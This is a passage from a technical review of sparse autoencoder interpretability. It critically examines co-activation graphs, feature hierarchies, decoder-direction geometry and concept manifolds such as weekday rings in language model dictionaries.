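| At least 5 | 15,165 | 1 |
| At least 10 | 5,286 | 0 |
| All 30 | 302 | 0 |

A link that appeared in only one of the 30 runs was almost certainly noise. By this estimate, only about 3.5 percent of the links that appeared at least twice should be false, but nearly three quarters of them appeared in no more than four runs. Most of these links are real in the sense that shuffling destroys them, but any one sample would probably miss them. The 302 links that appeared in all 30 runs join 227 features, less than 0.2 percent of the dictionary.

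Shuffling also removes both direct and indirect dependence, so a stronger result on the real data shows only that two features are related, not that the relation is direct. To test for directness, the method relies on the regression, which can control only for features that passed the screening and not for a common cause that no feature represents. Feature strengths are also mostly zeros and far from Gaussian, so a zero coefficient does not guarantee conditional independence. The Ising model, by contrast, models on-off variables directly. The online report accordingly describes its graphs as a thinned-out version of the correlations rather than a separate discovery.

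A more complex method does not guarantee a better grouping. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles, 2026) compared features by graphs of the tokens around their firings, but plain token counts grouped the features better on the study's own purity score, 0.854 to 0.760.

Showing that the network uses a group of features requires an intervention, as it does for single features. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues collected groups of co-active features from a handful of prompts on topics such as countries and their capitals. Removing a group changed the model's answers in predictable ways, and amplifying it produced answers that fit a different country or relation. This is good evidence that at least some co-activation groups affect the output. However, the researchers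 organized the prompts around known concepts and relations, so the experiment does not show that such groups can be found without knowing what to look for.

### From one-sided co-activation to parents and children

Conditional probability has a direction, which gives it an advantage over phi and Jaccard. In the worked example, A fires on 80 percent of B's tokens, but B fires on only 40 percent of A's. We would expect this if A stood for something general, such as tennis, and B for something more specific, such as tennis rackets. A researcher can therefore propose A as the parent and B as the child, and build a graph of such pairs without reading any labels.

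Frequent features also make this unreliable. If a parent has to fire on at least 90 percent of the child's tokens, C qualifies as B's parent and A does not. A feature that fires on every token qualifies as a parent of every other feature. True parents can also be missed, because a general feature sometimes doesn't fire where a specific one already covers its role, as *A is for Absorption* describes. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* derives this behavior from conditions that any optimal dictionary must satisfy, so better training would not necessarily remove it.

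O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to build such graphs in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They used dictionaries of text embeddings, where each embedding summarizes a whole document in one vector. The documents were abstracts of about 272,000 astrophysics papers and 153,000 machine-learning papers. They counted how many abstracts each pair of features fired on together, divided each count by one feature's frequency, dropped values below 0.1, and kept the strongest set of links that connects the features without forming a loop. They then pointed each link from the more frequent feature to the less frequent one. Removing the parent features and repeating the procedure revealed smaller families inside the larger ones.

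The typical family had five to seven features. In the two smaller astrophysics dictionaries, children fired with their parent about 11 times as often as with each other, while in the machine-learning dictionaries the ratio was between 1.2 and 3.5. Differences in how often features fire could produce much of this pattern, which O'Neill and colleagues take as a sign of hierarchy. If a parent fires on 10 percent of documents and each child on 1 percent, and all fire independently, each child still fires with the parent ten times as often as with a sibling. The tree shape isn't evidence of hierarchy either, because the procedure removes every loop. The study also relied on labels, since it included only features whose labels predicted their firing well.

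### Are the hierarchies meaningful?

Grandien and colleagues set out conditions that a meaningful hierarchy should satisfy and tested dictionaries against them. To build a graph from 500,000 captioned web images, they computed, for each pair of features, the share of one feature's total activation that falls on images where the other also fires. If the share was above 0.9, the other feature became a candidate parent of the first. They discarded features that fired on fewer than 20 images and features with a very large number of children, which removes the worst cases like C. They then measured the graph on another 500,000 images.

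Four of their scores use only activations:

- how often the parent fires when the child does
- how often the parent fires at least as strongly as the child when both are active
- how often an active parent has at least one active child
- whether the parent's strength rises with that of its strongest child

Two other scores approximate meaning without labels by measuring resemblance between image embeddings. One tests whether the images that activate the child resemble each other more than those that activate the parent do, as they should if the child is more specific. The other tests whether the children of one parent resemble each other. To validate these scores, however, the researchers did use human categories, from the known hierarchy of the ImageNet image collection.

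Ordinary TopK dictionaries did well on the scores used as proxies for meaning but badly on several that use activations. Children were generally more specific than their parents and similar to their siblings. But parents often fired without any of their children. When a parent and child fired together, their strengths were inconsistent, and a strong child tended to go with a weakened parent, which Grandien and colleagues call soft absorption. The graphs were also shallow. Only one method, which trains the same dictionary at several sparsities at once, gave many features at a third level or deeper.

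One design builds a hierarchy into the dictionary by dividing its features into fixed groups, so that a child can be active only under its assigned parent. Its parents and children fired together reliably, as the design requires, but the children were hardly ever more specific than their parents. Regular co-activation is therefore not enough to establish a hierarchy of meaning. Even when a graph passes every test, its features may be linked for an unexpected reason. In one CLIP dictionary, a parent feature covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards, probably because CLIP learned from captions and the word "pool" connects them. A researcher could not identify that connection from the activations alone.

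These graphs allow a child to have several parents, whereas several methods that build structure into training permit only one. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, tested whether features fit that restriction. Their method evaluates each possible set of parents as a whole, rather than each link separately. All the parents in the set must be active on most of the child's tokens. Their combined contribution to the reconstruction must resemble the child's, and do so more closely than the contributions of smaller or alternative sets. The child must also improve the reconstruction beyond what its parents achieve. The method then retrains the dictionary to fit the graph and repeats the process.

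On a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, 65 percent of the 30,718 active features had no relations at all. Of the 7,091 with at least one parent, 1,670, or 23.55 percent, had several. The share was already 25 percent in the graph built before the first round of retraining, so retraining does not seem to have created these cases. But the criteria for choosing parents were the same throughout, so the exact share may depend on them.

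A tree allows each feature only one parent, which can lose information. For example, a feature for references to appellants in lawsuits had three parents, and all three were active on 442 of the 484 tokens where it fired. The child fired on 98.7 percent of the tokens where all three parents fired together, but on at most 38 percent of any single parent's tokens, so it comes close to marking their overlap. When scored on how well they matched the child's contribution, the best single parent reached only 0.25, compared with 0.45 for the best pair and 0.55 for all three. Shen and colleagues picked this case because its vocabulary is easy to read, so it may be cleaner than most.

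They ran three checks on samples of relations, using text that was not used to build the graph. Two checks used only activations and tested whether the dependence held on the new text and whether the child still added something beyond its parents. In the third, a language model judged whether the features' labels described a sensible step from general to specific. The model was not told which method had produced the relation.

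| Relations with several parents | Dependence holds up | Child adds something | Labels make sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained dictionary | 97% | 92% | 75% |
| Ordinary dictionary, graph added afterwards | 33% | 66% | 58% |

The high scores in the first two columns are weaker evidence than they look, because the retraining rewards the same kinds of property that these checks measure. The ordinary dictionary was not retrained this way, and only a third of its multi-parent relations held up on new text. The evidence against trees is thus strongest for dictionaries trained to have this kind of structure. The third column is a more independent check because the training used no labels, and the retrained dictionary did better there too. Even so, a quarter of its relations did not make sense to the judge. Some of these may have failed because of poor labels, but others are probably statistical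 regularities without a general-to-specific meaning.

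## Do the directions of features have a meaningful arrangement?

Co-activation depends on the text that a researcher runs through the network, but the decoder weights alone show how the features' directions are arranged. The usual way to compare two directions is cosine similarity, their inner product divided by their lengths:

cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) = dᵢ·dⱼ / (‖dᵢ‖ ‖dⱼ‖)

It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

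Most studies compare decoder directions rather than encoder directions. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) defends this choice because the encoder works as a gate that must stay closed on typical activations, while the decoder contains what the feature writes into the residual stream. The two directions can differ a lot. In their dictionaries of text embeddings, O'Neill and colleagues found a mean cosine of 0.57 between a feature's encoder and decoder directions. The match was worse for features with close neighbors, probably because their encoders have to distinguish between similar directions. A high cosine between two features' decoder directions therefore means only that the features add similar vectors when they fire. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that it does not show whether they fire on the same tokens or whether one affects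 the other.

### How close would random directions be?

The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. If we use the first direction as an axis, the cosine is the second unit vector's coordinate along that axis. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so the standard deviation is about 0.02. If a dictionary had 16,384 random directions, a typical feature's nearest neighbor would have a cosine of about 0.08 with it, and only about 1 percent of features would have a neighbor above 0.1.

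Averages over all pairs are bad at detecting departures from this baseline. For F features of length one, the mean squared cosine is at least (F − d)/(d(F − 1)). In the example, the square root of that minimum is 0.019 and random directions give 0.021, so a low average overlap does not indicate a careful arrangement. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, point out that copies of a single perpendicular set reach the minimum. Seven copies of 2,304 perpendicular directions would make a dictionary of 16,128 features with the lowest possible average overlap, even though every feature would have six exact duplicates.

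Distances to the nearest neighbor are more informative. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, plotted them for Gemma Scope dictionaries on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Nearest neighbors were much closer than random directions would be, though few were nearly identical. In some dictionaries, between 10 and 100 features had a neighbor with a cosine above 0.97. In the one dictionary where Michaud and colleagues checked these features, which had about 262,000 features in total, all of those neighbors were dead, meaning they never fired across more than 250 million tokens. The closest pairs there were leftovers of training, so dead features are worth removing before studying the geometry. A less extreme version of the problem is harder to spot. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) notes that a feature's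 decoder direction can be correct while its encoder activation is almost never high enough, relative to other features, for it to fire.

The closeness of features also depends on the dictionary. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) selected the best feature for each of 23 word beginnings, such as "ab" and "ac". The median cosine between these features was 0.14 in a dictionary of 32,768 features with 64 active at a time, and 0.008 in one of 131,072 with 128 active. Dictionary size and the number of active features both changed, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The word beginnings were the same both times, so the closeness of their features in the first dictionary is not a fixed property of the network.

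### What can a two-dimensional map show?

Much of the interest in feature geometry comes from maps of dictionary features. Bricken and colleagues, and later Templeton, Conerly and colleagues in a 2024 Anthropic study, drew these maps with a method called UMAP. According to *The Geometry of Concepts*, both teams noticed neighborhoods of related features. In one example, *Llama Scope* (2024), which accompanied a set of dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, started from a feature for historical events that harmed humanity and collected the 36 features with the most similar decoder directions from three dictionaries. GPT-4o's descriptions of all 36 had to do with wars, pandemics, natural disasters or similar events. These descriptions are the evidence that the features are related, since every feature has nearest neighbors and a map of them will show a group whatever they mean.

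A flat map of a dictionary has to misrepresent most of its distances. The distance between two directions of length one is √(2 − 2cos), which is 1.41 for perpendicular directions and about 1.36 for a feature and its nearest random neighbor. Nearly all pairs are therefore about equally far apart, but a plane can hold only three points that are all equally far from each other. UMAP and a similar method, t-SNE, prioritize neighborhoods. They measure the distances around each point relative to that point's own neighbors and place close neighbors together, so a nearest neighbor with a cosine of 0.08 can end up as close on the map as one with a cosine of 0.8. Cluster sizes and the gaps between clusters are also unreliable, and can change with the settings or the random starting position.

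The measure of distance also matters. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024) mapped the features of an ordinary dictionary for the image network InceptionV1 by cosine similarity. The map showed structure within families of features, such as curve detectors, but the boundaries between families were blurred. The families were much clearer when the paper used a special type of dictionary and a custom distance that accounted for rotations and reflections of the image.

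A map without clusters is also inconclusive. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), UMAP maps of dictionaries for models of gene activity in single cells were shapeless clouds. The study attributes this to the decoder directions being nearly perpendicular, with a mean cosine of 0.0007, but clusters can exist even when the mean is near zero. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) reports the same mean for random features from one layer of a language model, yet a set of features for informal language, selected because they recur across languages, did cluster. That study measured the clustering in the full space and used a map only to illustrate it, which is safer.

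### Do features form parallelograms?

Some older language models represented words by vectors in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" was close to "queen". The four words form a rough parallelogram, and the side from "man" to "woman" represents the change in gender. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues looked for such shapes among the features of Gemma 2 2B. Four directions a, b, c and d form a parallelogram if b − a ≈ d − c, and a trapezoid if one difference is only a multiple of the other. The researchers computed the difference between every pair of features and grouped the differences with k-means, an algorithm that clusters vectors around a chosen number of centers. Each group should correspond to one relation, such as the step from a country to its capital.

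This search without labels found mostly noise, perhaps partly because differences resemble each other whenever they share a feature. If a, b and c are perpendicular and have length one, then (b − a)·(c − a) = ‖a‖² = 1. Both differences have length √2, so their cosine is 0.5, about 24 standard deviations above chance for random directions. K-means could easily group differences by a shared feature rather than a shared relation.

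Li and colleagues had a different explanation, which was that distractions such as word length hid the shapes. They looked at the network's activations in an early layer instead of features, using pairs of words whose relation was already known. Even there, Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern were far from forming a parallelogram or trapezoid. The differences varied most along a direction that tracked word length, and "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three words. The shapes became much clearer after they removed such distractions with linear discriminant analysis, which keeps the directions along which groups differ a lot relative to the variation inside each group.

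The method needs to know which word pairs share a relation, so the cleaned-up result depends on labels. It also chooses directions that separate the groups, so some improvement is guaranteed. With fewer pairs than dimensions, it can generally separate even randomly assigned groups. The clear shapes appeared in the network's activations, not in the dictionary. Early-layer features often correspond to single tokens, so similar shapes may well exist among them, but the only direct search of the features found almost none.

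### Do features that fire together lie together?

The study has much better evidence at a larger scale. Li and colleagues ran 50,000 documents through Gemma 2 2B and recorded the features of a layer-12 dictionary with about 16,000 features and an L0 of 41. They counted two features as firing together if both exceeded a strength of 1 somewhere in the same block of 256 tokens. They then used spectral clustering to divide the features into groups with strong links inside and weak links between them. They call these groups lobes, after the regions of a brain. The procedure did not use the features' directions, so any match between lobes and geometry is not built into the method.

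With two lobes, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for long texts such as scientific papers. These descriptions come from the names of the document collections, but those names weren't needed to find the lobes.

Li and colleagues compared the lobes with the decoder directions in two ways. First, they clustered the features by cosine similarity and measured how well these clusters agreed with the lobes, using adjusted mutual information, which averages zero for unrelated groupings. The score was 954 standard deviations above what they got after shuffling the geometric cluster labels. Second, they trained a simple classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction. On features left out of training, its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above that of classifiers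 trained on random directions. Of the five measures of co-activation they tried, phi gave the best match.

These figures show that the lobes and the directions are related, but they are a poor measure of how closely the two agree, because the number of standard deviations grows with the number of features. Suppose that both methods divide 16,384 features into two equal halves. If the halves agree on 64 percent of features, where chance gives 50, their correlation φ is 0.28 and their mutual information is about φ²/2, or 0.04. Shuffling the labels gives mutual information with a standard deviation of only about 1/(√2 · 16,384), or 0.00004, so even 64 percent agreement is more than 900 standard deviations above chance. The published 954 may come from a division into more groups, but agreement of roughly this strength could produce it.

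As with the co-activation graphs above, a result far above shuffled data can have an uninteresting cause. In another layer-12 dictionary, Li and colleagues ranked features by how often they fire and found that the last third pointed more toward the directions along which activations vary most. Firing rate is therefore related to direction, and it also affects phi, so the lobes could be a by-product of firing rates. A stricter control would test this by shuffling labels only among features with similar firing rates.

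The match between direction and co-activation does not seem to be universal. In the single-cell study, features from the same co-activation module were closer in direction than features from different modules by only 0.075 standard deviations. With 10.6 million pairs in a dictionary of 4,608 features, such a small difference could still be highly statistically significant, but it would be useless for predicting which features fire together.

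### The shape of the whole dictionary

Li and colleagues also treated the feature directions as a cloud of points and measured its variance along each principal component. Random directions would form a nearly round cloud. With 16,384 of them in 2,304 dimensions, the hundredth-largest variance would be about 90 percent of the largest. In the real layer-12 dictionary, the top hundred variances fell roughly as a power of their rank, with an exponent of −0.47, which puts the hundredth at 11 percent of the largest. The exponents for layers 0 and 24 were −0.24 and −0.25, which puts the hundredth at about a third. The researchers speculate that middle layers may compress information into fewer directions.

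Borobia and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about unevenness without fitting a curve. They studied how much the other features interfere when someone reads off one feature's strength with the best possible linear rule. The interference depends on each feature's leverage,

hᵢ = dᵢᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹dᵢ

which is low for a feature in a crowded part of the space. The leverages always add up to d, and the average interference is lowest when they are all equal. Random directions came within 0.05 percent of that minimum. All 40 published weight matrices in the study had more interference than random directions, by between about 0.5 and 20 percent. Only 24 of the 40 were sparse-autoencoder decoders, and the rest were MLP weights from a single model. Dictionaries trained in the same way on a randomly initialised network had almost none of the excess.

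The layer affected the excess more than the width did. In a series of dictionaries for Pythia-160M, the excess stayed near 7 percent while the number of features grew sixteenfold. For Qwen3-8B, it was 20 percent at layer 17 and 2 percent at the last layer. The middle layers were the most uneven in all three Qwen models, which fits the steeper exponent in the middle of Gemma. But unevenness varied irregularly from layer to layer in the two other model families with data from several layers, so it isn't safe to assume that models generally have a bottleneck in the middle.

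Li and colleagues' last statistic, clustering entropy, is harder to use. It is the entropy of a Gaussian cloud with the same variances as the real cloud, minus the entropy of the real cloud, which they estimate from the distances between near neighbors. Tighter clustering shortens those distances and should make the statistic larger. Yet the paper describes the middle layers as both especially clustered and reduced in clustering entropy, which contradicts its own definition. The printed formula for the Gaussian's entropy also adds up the logarithms of the variances, whereas the standard formula adds up half of each logarithm. If the computation used the printed formula, differences in overall shape between layers would show up as differences in clustering.

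### Does geometry add anything to co-activation?

Individual pairs of features with similar directions also tend to activate together. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, features had a higher phi with their nearest neighbors in direction than with random features, though this was less clear in layer 0 than in layer 12. The simplest account of superposition does not predict this, because in that account features spread out to limit interference. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that the specific positions of features hold information that superposition alone does not explain.

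Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, offer an explanation based on word statistics. They trained a small autoencoder on lists of which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage of Wikipedia. It has fewer dimensions than words, and it reconstructs word i as

f̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ + bᵢ)

where fᵢ is 1 if the word is present, wᵢ is its direction, bᵢ is a constant, and the sum runs over all other words j. For unrelated words the sum is noise, and small inner products are best. For words that occur together, the overlap helps. "December" in a passage is evidence for "Christmas", so the model gains by giving the two words similar directions. In 81 percent of the passages that contained "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction.

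The autoencoder grouped words by meaning with only 200 dimensions, and the months lay on a circle in calendar order in a model with 1,000 dimensions. The clusters faded at 800 dimensions but came back when training penalized large weights, as language model training usually does. The autoencoder only stores lists of words, so lobes for code and prose could arise from word statistics alone. If so, the geometry would mostly repeat what co-activation already shows.

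In the same study, Prieto and colleagues trained another small network to tell in which direction one American city lies from another. No pair of cities appeared more than once, so the network had no co-occurrences to copy, but its vectors for the cities still contained a map. A linear rule fitted on some cities predicted the coordinates of the others with an R² of 0.98. The network clearly used this geometry, since keeping only the directions that hold the coordinates lowered its accuracy from 98 to 93 percent, while removing them lowered it to 22 percent. However, the vectors were the network's own rather than dictionary features, and the researchers needed the true coordinates to find the map.

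Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that the cosine between two dictionary features' directions and their co-activation do not limit each other, even when the reconstruction is perfect, which is a reason to measure both. Two features can share one direction and divide its inputs between them, so that their cosine is 1 and they never fire together. Two perpendicular features can also fire on exactly the same inputs in fixed proportion, a relationship that cosine misses. Cosine can also miss features that jointly trace a curved shape, and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) relies on co-activation for those.

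Suvorikova and colleagues also show how the two combine. Let hⱼ and hₖ be the strengths of two features, and suppose that the rest of the network acts on the activation as a fixed linear map J. The similarity between the changes in output from removing each feature is then

ρ · cos(Jdⱼ, Jdₖ), with ρ = E[hⱼhₖ] / √(E[hⱼ²]E[hₖ²])

Here ρ measures co-activation, weighted by strength. If ρ is 0.8 and the cosine is 0.5, the effects have a similarity of 0.4. The similarity therefore depends on direction as well as co-activation, but the relevant angle is the one between the vectors after the network has transformed them by J. J can map perpendicular directions to the same direction, and it can shrink a direction almost to zero if the output hardly depends on it. A real network is not linear, so the formula is at best an approximation for small contributions, and J changes with the input.

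## Can a group of features reveal a concept that no single feature holds?

Each feature in a dictionary adds one fixed direction, and only its strength changes from token to token. That suits a concept that is either present or absent, or present to some degree. The days of the week don't fit as well, because they form a cycle in which Sunday is next to Monday as well as to Saturday. Seven days can have seven positions on a line, but then the first and the last are far apart. A circle solves this with two coordinates. If t runs from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, the position of a day is

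(cos(2πt/7), sin(2πt/7))

Tuesday and Sunday have the same first coordinate, 0.62, and only the second tells them apart.

A dictionary could still cover the week with seven features, one for each day. The angles between the features' directions would then encode the order of the days. If the directions were evenly spaced around a circle, those for neighboring days would have a cosine of 0.62, and those for days three apart would have a cosine of −0.90. If seven nearly perpendicular directions replaced them, every feature would still fire on the same tokens and keep its label, but all the days would be about equally far apart and their order would be lost. Superposition alone would favor the perpendicular version, so a ring of weekdays supports the argument above that superposition does not fully explain where features lie.

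### What makes a concept irreducible?

Any two unrelated features span a plane, so it takes more than two dimensions' worth of activity to show that a concept is truly two-dimensional. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, propose a definition. They call a multi-dimensional representation reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts, a and b, that meet either of two conditions:

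- The parts are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Latitude and longitude might be an example.
- The points form a mixture of two separate sets, one of which has fewer dimensions. This would happen if each breed of dog had its own direction and only one breed came up at a time.

A circle meets neither condition. However you rotate it, knowing one coordinate of a point leaves at most two possible values for the other, and no line contains a large share of the circle's points.

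Real activations never satisfy such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. For a two-dimensional cloud of points f, they are

S = min I(a; b)

M = max P(|v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²])

S is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations. M is the largest share of points that fits inside a thin band around some line. The parameters v and c define the line, and ε, set to 0.1, controls the width of the band. An irreducible shape has a high S and a low M. Seven tight clusters on a ring, one for each day of the week, are harder to recognize this way than a continuous circle, because a line can pass through two of the clusters. M is therefore at least 2/7 if all days are equally common.

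### Searching for shapes in clusters of features

Two features are enough to span a circle's plane, but both would have to be active nearly everywhere on it, which the sparsity penalty discourages. When Michaud and colleagues trained dictionaries of 4, 8 and 24 features on points from a circle, the features spread out around it. In the larger dictionaries each fired on a shorter arc, and the loss fell slightly. Neighboring arcs have similar directions, so a chain of high cosines should connect all the features on a circle. Engels and colleagues base their search on such chains:

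1. Cluster the features by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions.
2. Rebuild the activations from one cluster at a time, setting all other features to zero and skipping tokens on which no feature in the cluster fires.
3. Plot the rebuilt activations along their principal components and look for irreducible shapes, either by eye or with S and M.

On synthetic data with two circles in perpendicular planes, the method recovered both almost exactly, although the researchers had set the number of clusters to two.

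In layer 7 of GPT-2, they divided about 25,000 features into 1,000 clusters. Three clusters contained rings, for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, all in calendar order. A dictionary of 65,536 features for layer 8 of the open model Mistral 7B was too large for the same clustering algorithm, so they linked each feature to its two nearest neighbors and dropped links with a cosine similarity below 0.5. This left roughly 2,700 clusters, in which they again found rings for days and months.

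Most of the clusters the researchers examined, about 500 in GPT-2 and about 2,000 in Mistral, revealed no such concept. In Mistral, they found no other shape that was both interesting and clearly irreducible. Such concepts may be rare, but the researchers were looking for known shapes, such as circles, in flat projections and could easily have missed a shape that needs more dimensions. They also suggest that the clustering may be too weak, or that people failed to interpret some of the shapes.

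The automatic scores help narrow the search. When Engels and colleagues ranked the 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by S(1 − M), days came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. Months fell to 105th under another way of combining the scores. Replacing every token with a code number would not change the ranking or the ring. But a person had to color the ring's points by token and recognize the words to see that it represented the days of the week.

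The rings usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component measured intensity, which set the ring's radius, so the whole shape was closer to a cone. The varying radius matters because Michaud and colleagues worry that a large dictionary might use its features on ever finer arcs of common shapes and miss rarer concepts. In their experiments, dictionaries did not tile shapes that varied in both radius and angle, and the loss soon stopped improving. They leave open whether dictionaries tile the shapes found in real networks.

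### Does the network use the ring?

Engels and colleagues tested this with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly. The researchers then moved the activation to another day's place on the ring in the weekday cluster's plane, and set everything outside the plane to its average. If the network uses this plane to determine the day, its answer should change to fit the new day.

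The intervention raised the new answer's score above the old one's by 2.01 on average. A plane fitted directly to the known weekdays at the same layer gave a lead of 2.58. Two layers earlier, the cluster's plane still gave a lead of 2.32, while the directly fitted one had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the unlabeled search found something the network uses, even though the intervention required knowing which point on the ring was which day. A model can have the ring without being able to solve the problems. GPT-2 has one but solved only 8 of the 49 problems, about as many as guessing among seven days would.

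Positions between the named points on the ring are also meaningful. In Mistral, "winter" fell between December and January, and in a late layer "very early on Monday" lay closer to Sunday than "very late on Monday" did. We would not expect this weekday ordering if the model represented the days as seven separate concepts.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

Clustering by direction assumes that features on the same manifold point in similar directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) questions this assumption, starting from the different ways a dictionary can represent a manifold.

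In the most compact case, called capture, the same few features reconstruct the entire shape. Let k be the number of dimensions of the flat space that contains the manifold, which is 2 for a circle and 3 for a sphere. A dictionary captures the manifold at precision ε if there is a fixed group G of at most k features such that

‖x − Σ zᵢ(x)dᵢ‖ ≤ ε

for every point x on the manifold, where the sum runs over the features in G. The features then serve as coordinate axes, and their strengths change smoothly as x moves.

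The alternative is tiling, in which each feature covers only part of the manifold. Tiling has two forms. In shattering, the parts hardly overlap, so the active feature changes as x moves. In dilution, the parts overlap heavily and several features fire at each point, but no group of k features is enough to represent the whole manifold. All of these arrangements can give a low reconstruction error, so the error alone does not distinguish them.

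The paper's subspace recovery theorem gives conditions for capture. Let μ be the largest absolute cosine between any two features in the dictionary. Suppose that some group of k features spans the manifold's space, that the reconstruction error is at most λ, and that

μ < 1/(2k − 1)

Then an idealized decoder captures the manifold with an error of at most a constant times λ. μ has to be below 1/3 for a circle and below 1/7 for a torus, which needs four dimensions here.

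Real dictionaries are unlikely to meet these conditions. Any three directions in a plane include two with an absolute cosine of at least 0.5, so the theorem doesn't apply to a circle with three or more features in its plane. The cosine limit also applies to every pair in the dictionary, and the Mistral dictionary had thousands of features with a neighbor above 0.5. Even when the conditions hold, the theorem covers only what a dictionary's directions make possible, which can differ from what a trained encoder does. Its idealized decoder can use negative strengths, but an SAE can't. Without negative strengths, two features can reach only the wedge between their directions, which can't contain a circle centered on zero. A constant offset can move the circle into the wedge, but the SAE would add that offset to every token, including those where the circle is absent.

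### A test with 48 known shapes

To see which case occurs in practice, the researchers built synthetic activations from known shapes. They used six variants each of eight types (circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, disks and line segments), scaled all 48 shapes to the same average size, and placed each at a random orientation in 128-dimensional space. Each activation was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen shapes, plus a little noise. They trained TopK dictionaries of 512 features on 2 million of these activations, with between 3 and 25 features active at a time.

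Capture was measured by keeping only the few features whose directions explained the most variation in one shape, then comparing the resulting reconstruction with that shape's true contribution. Capture was best with about four active features and worse with fewer or more. With more, the dictionaries moved into dilution.

This optimum is a little odd, because spanning four of these shapes takes about ten features on average, so a dictionary limited to four active features can't have captured all of them fully. The decline below the optimum also rests on a single setting, three active features. The test is stronger evidence that the number of active features changes how a dictionary represents a shape than that any particular number is best.

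### What happens in Llama 3.1 8B?

For a real network, Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers wrote or collected texts in which one quantity varies, such as "They are 40 years old" with different ages. They recorded the activations at layer 19 on the last token. The activations for colors, temperatures, ages, dates and several other quantities formed smooth shapes. When the researchers moved an activation step by step from the average for one value to the average for the next, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, the probabilities of the related words also changed smoothly.

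They trained five types of SAE on this layer, with 32,768 or 65,536 features, and repeated the capture test. The explained variation leveled off only when the group had far more than k features. Since k + 1 suitable directions can cover k dimensions without negative strengths, the ban on negative strengths can't account for such large groups. On average, then, the dictionaries were in the diluted state.

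Individual features still responded to limited parts of a shape. Some features for years fired every ten years, on a particular last digit, while others followed the decade. Plotting a feature's strength against the year gives a smooth bump or a row of bumps, much like the response curves of neurons. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a shorter account from Goodfire, the interpretability company where the researchers work, describes two features at opposite ends of the temperature manifold. One is labeled "Cold weather and its effects", and the other has a label about extreme heat. Both labels can be correct without showing that the two features belong to one scale. Positions along a manifold also agreed much better across dictionaries than individual features did.

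### Finding the groups with an Ising model

Even when features on the same manifold don't point in similar directions, their firing patterns may still connect them. Raw co-activation mixes direct and indirect dependence, and features that fire everywhere dominate it. The researchers therefore use the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets.

The first step discards the strengths. Each feature gets the value sᵢ = +1 on a token where it fires and −1 where it is silent. The model then assigns a probability to every possible pattern of firing:

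p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The first sum is over pairs of features and the second is over single features. The number hᵢ is the feature's field, which represents its tendency to fire apart from its links to other features. A feature with no links that fires on 1 percent of tokens has a field of about −2.3. A feature that fires on nearly every token gets a large positive field, which accounts for its firing alongside so many others without strong links.

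Jᵢⱼ is the coupling between features i and j. If feature j switches from silent to active while all other features stay the same, the odds that feature i fires are multiplied by exp(4Jᵢⱼ). A coupling of 0.5 multiplies the odds by about 7.4, and a coupling of −0.5 divides them by the same amount. If the coupling is zero, the two features are independent once the rest are known.

The signs of the couplings should show how the dictionary represents a manifold. Under capture, the same features fire at every point, so their couplings are mostly positive. Under shattering, one feature's firing rules out the others, so the couplings are negative. Under dilution, couplings are positive between features that cover the same region and negative between features that cover different regions.

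Computing the probabilities exactly would require summing over every possible pattern, which is infeasible even for 512 features. The researchers instead choose the couplings and fields that best predict each feature from all the others, with a penalty against overfitting. This method is similar to the nodewise LASSO described earlier, but suited to on-off variables. An algorithm then divides the features into groups with strong internal couplings. It ignores the couplings' signs, so features that exclude each other can still be grouped together. Finally, a few principal components must explain most of the variation in a group's strengths.

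In the synthetic test, the groups matched the true shapes best with roughly 8 to 16 active features, and reconstructions from the groups reproduced all eight types of shape. The method therefore worked on dictionaries that had not captured the shapes compactly.

TopK dictionaries make the couplings harder to interpret. A zero coupling is guaranteed to mean conditional independence only if every firing pattern is possible. TopK allows only patterns with k active features, so the states of all the other features determine whether the last one fires. The success on synthetic data shows that the groups can still be useful, but a negative coupling could partly reflect the limit on how many features can fire at once.

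### Why did similarity of direction fail?

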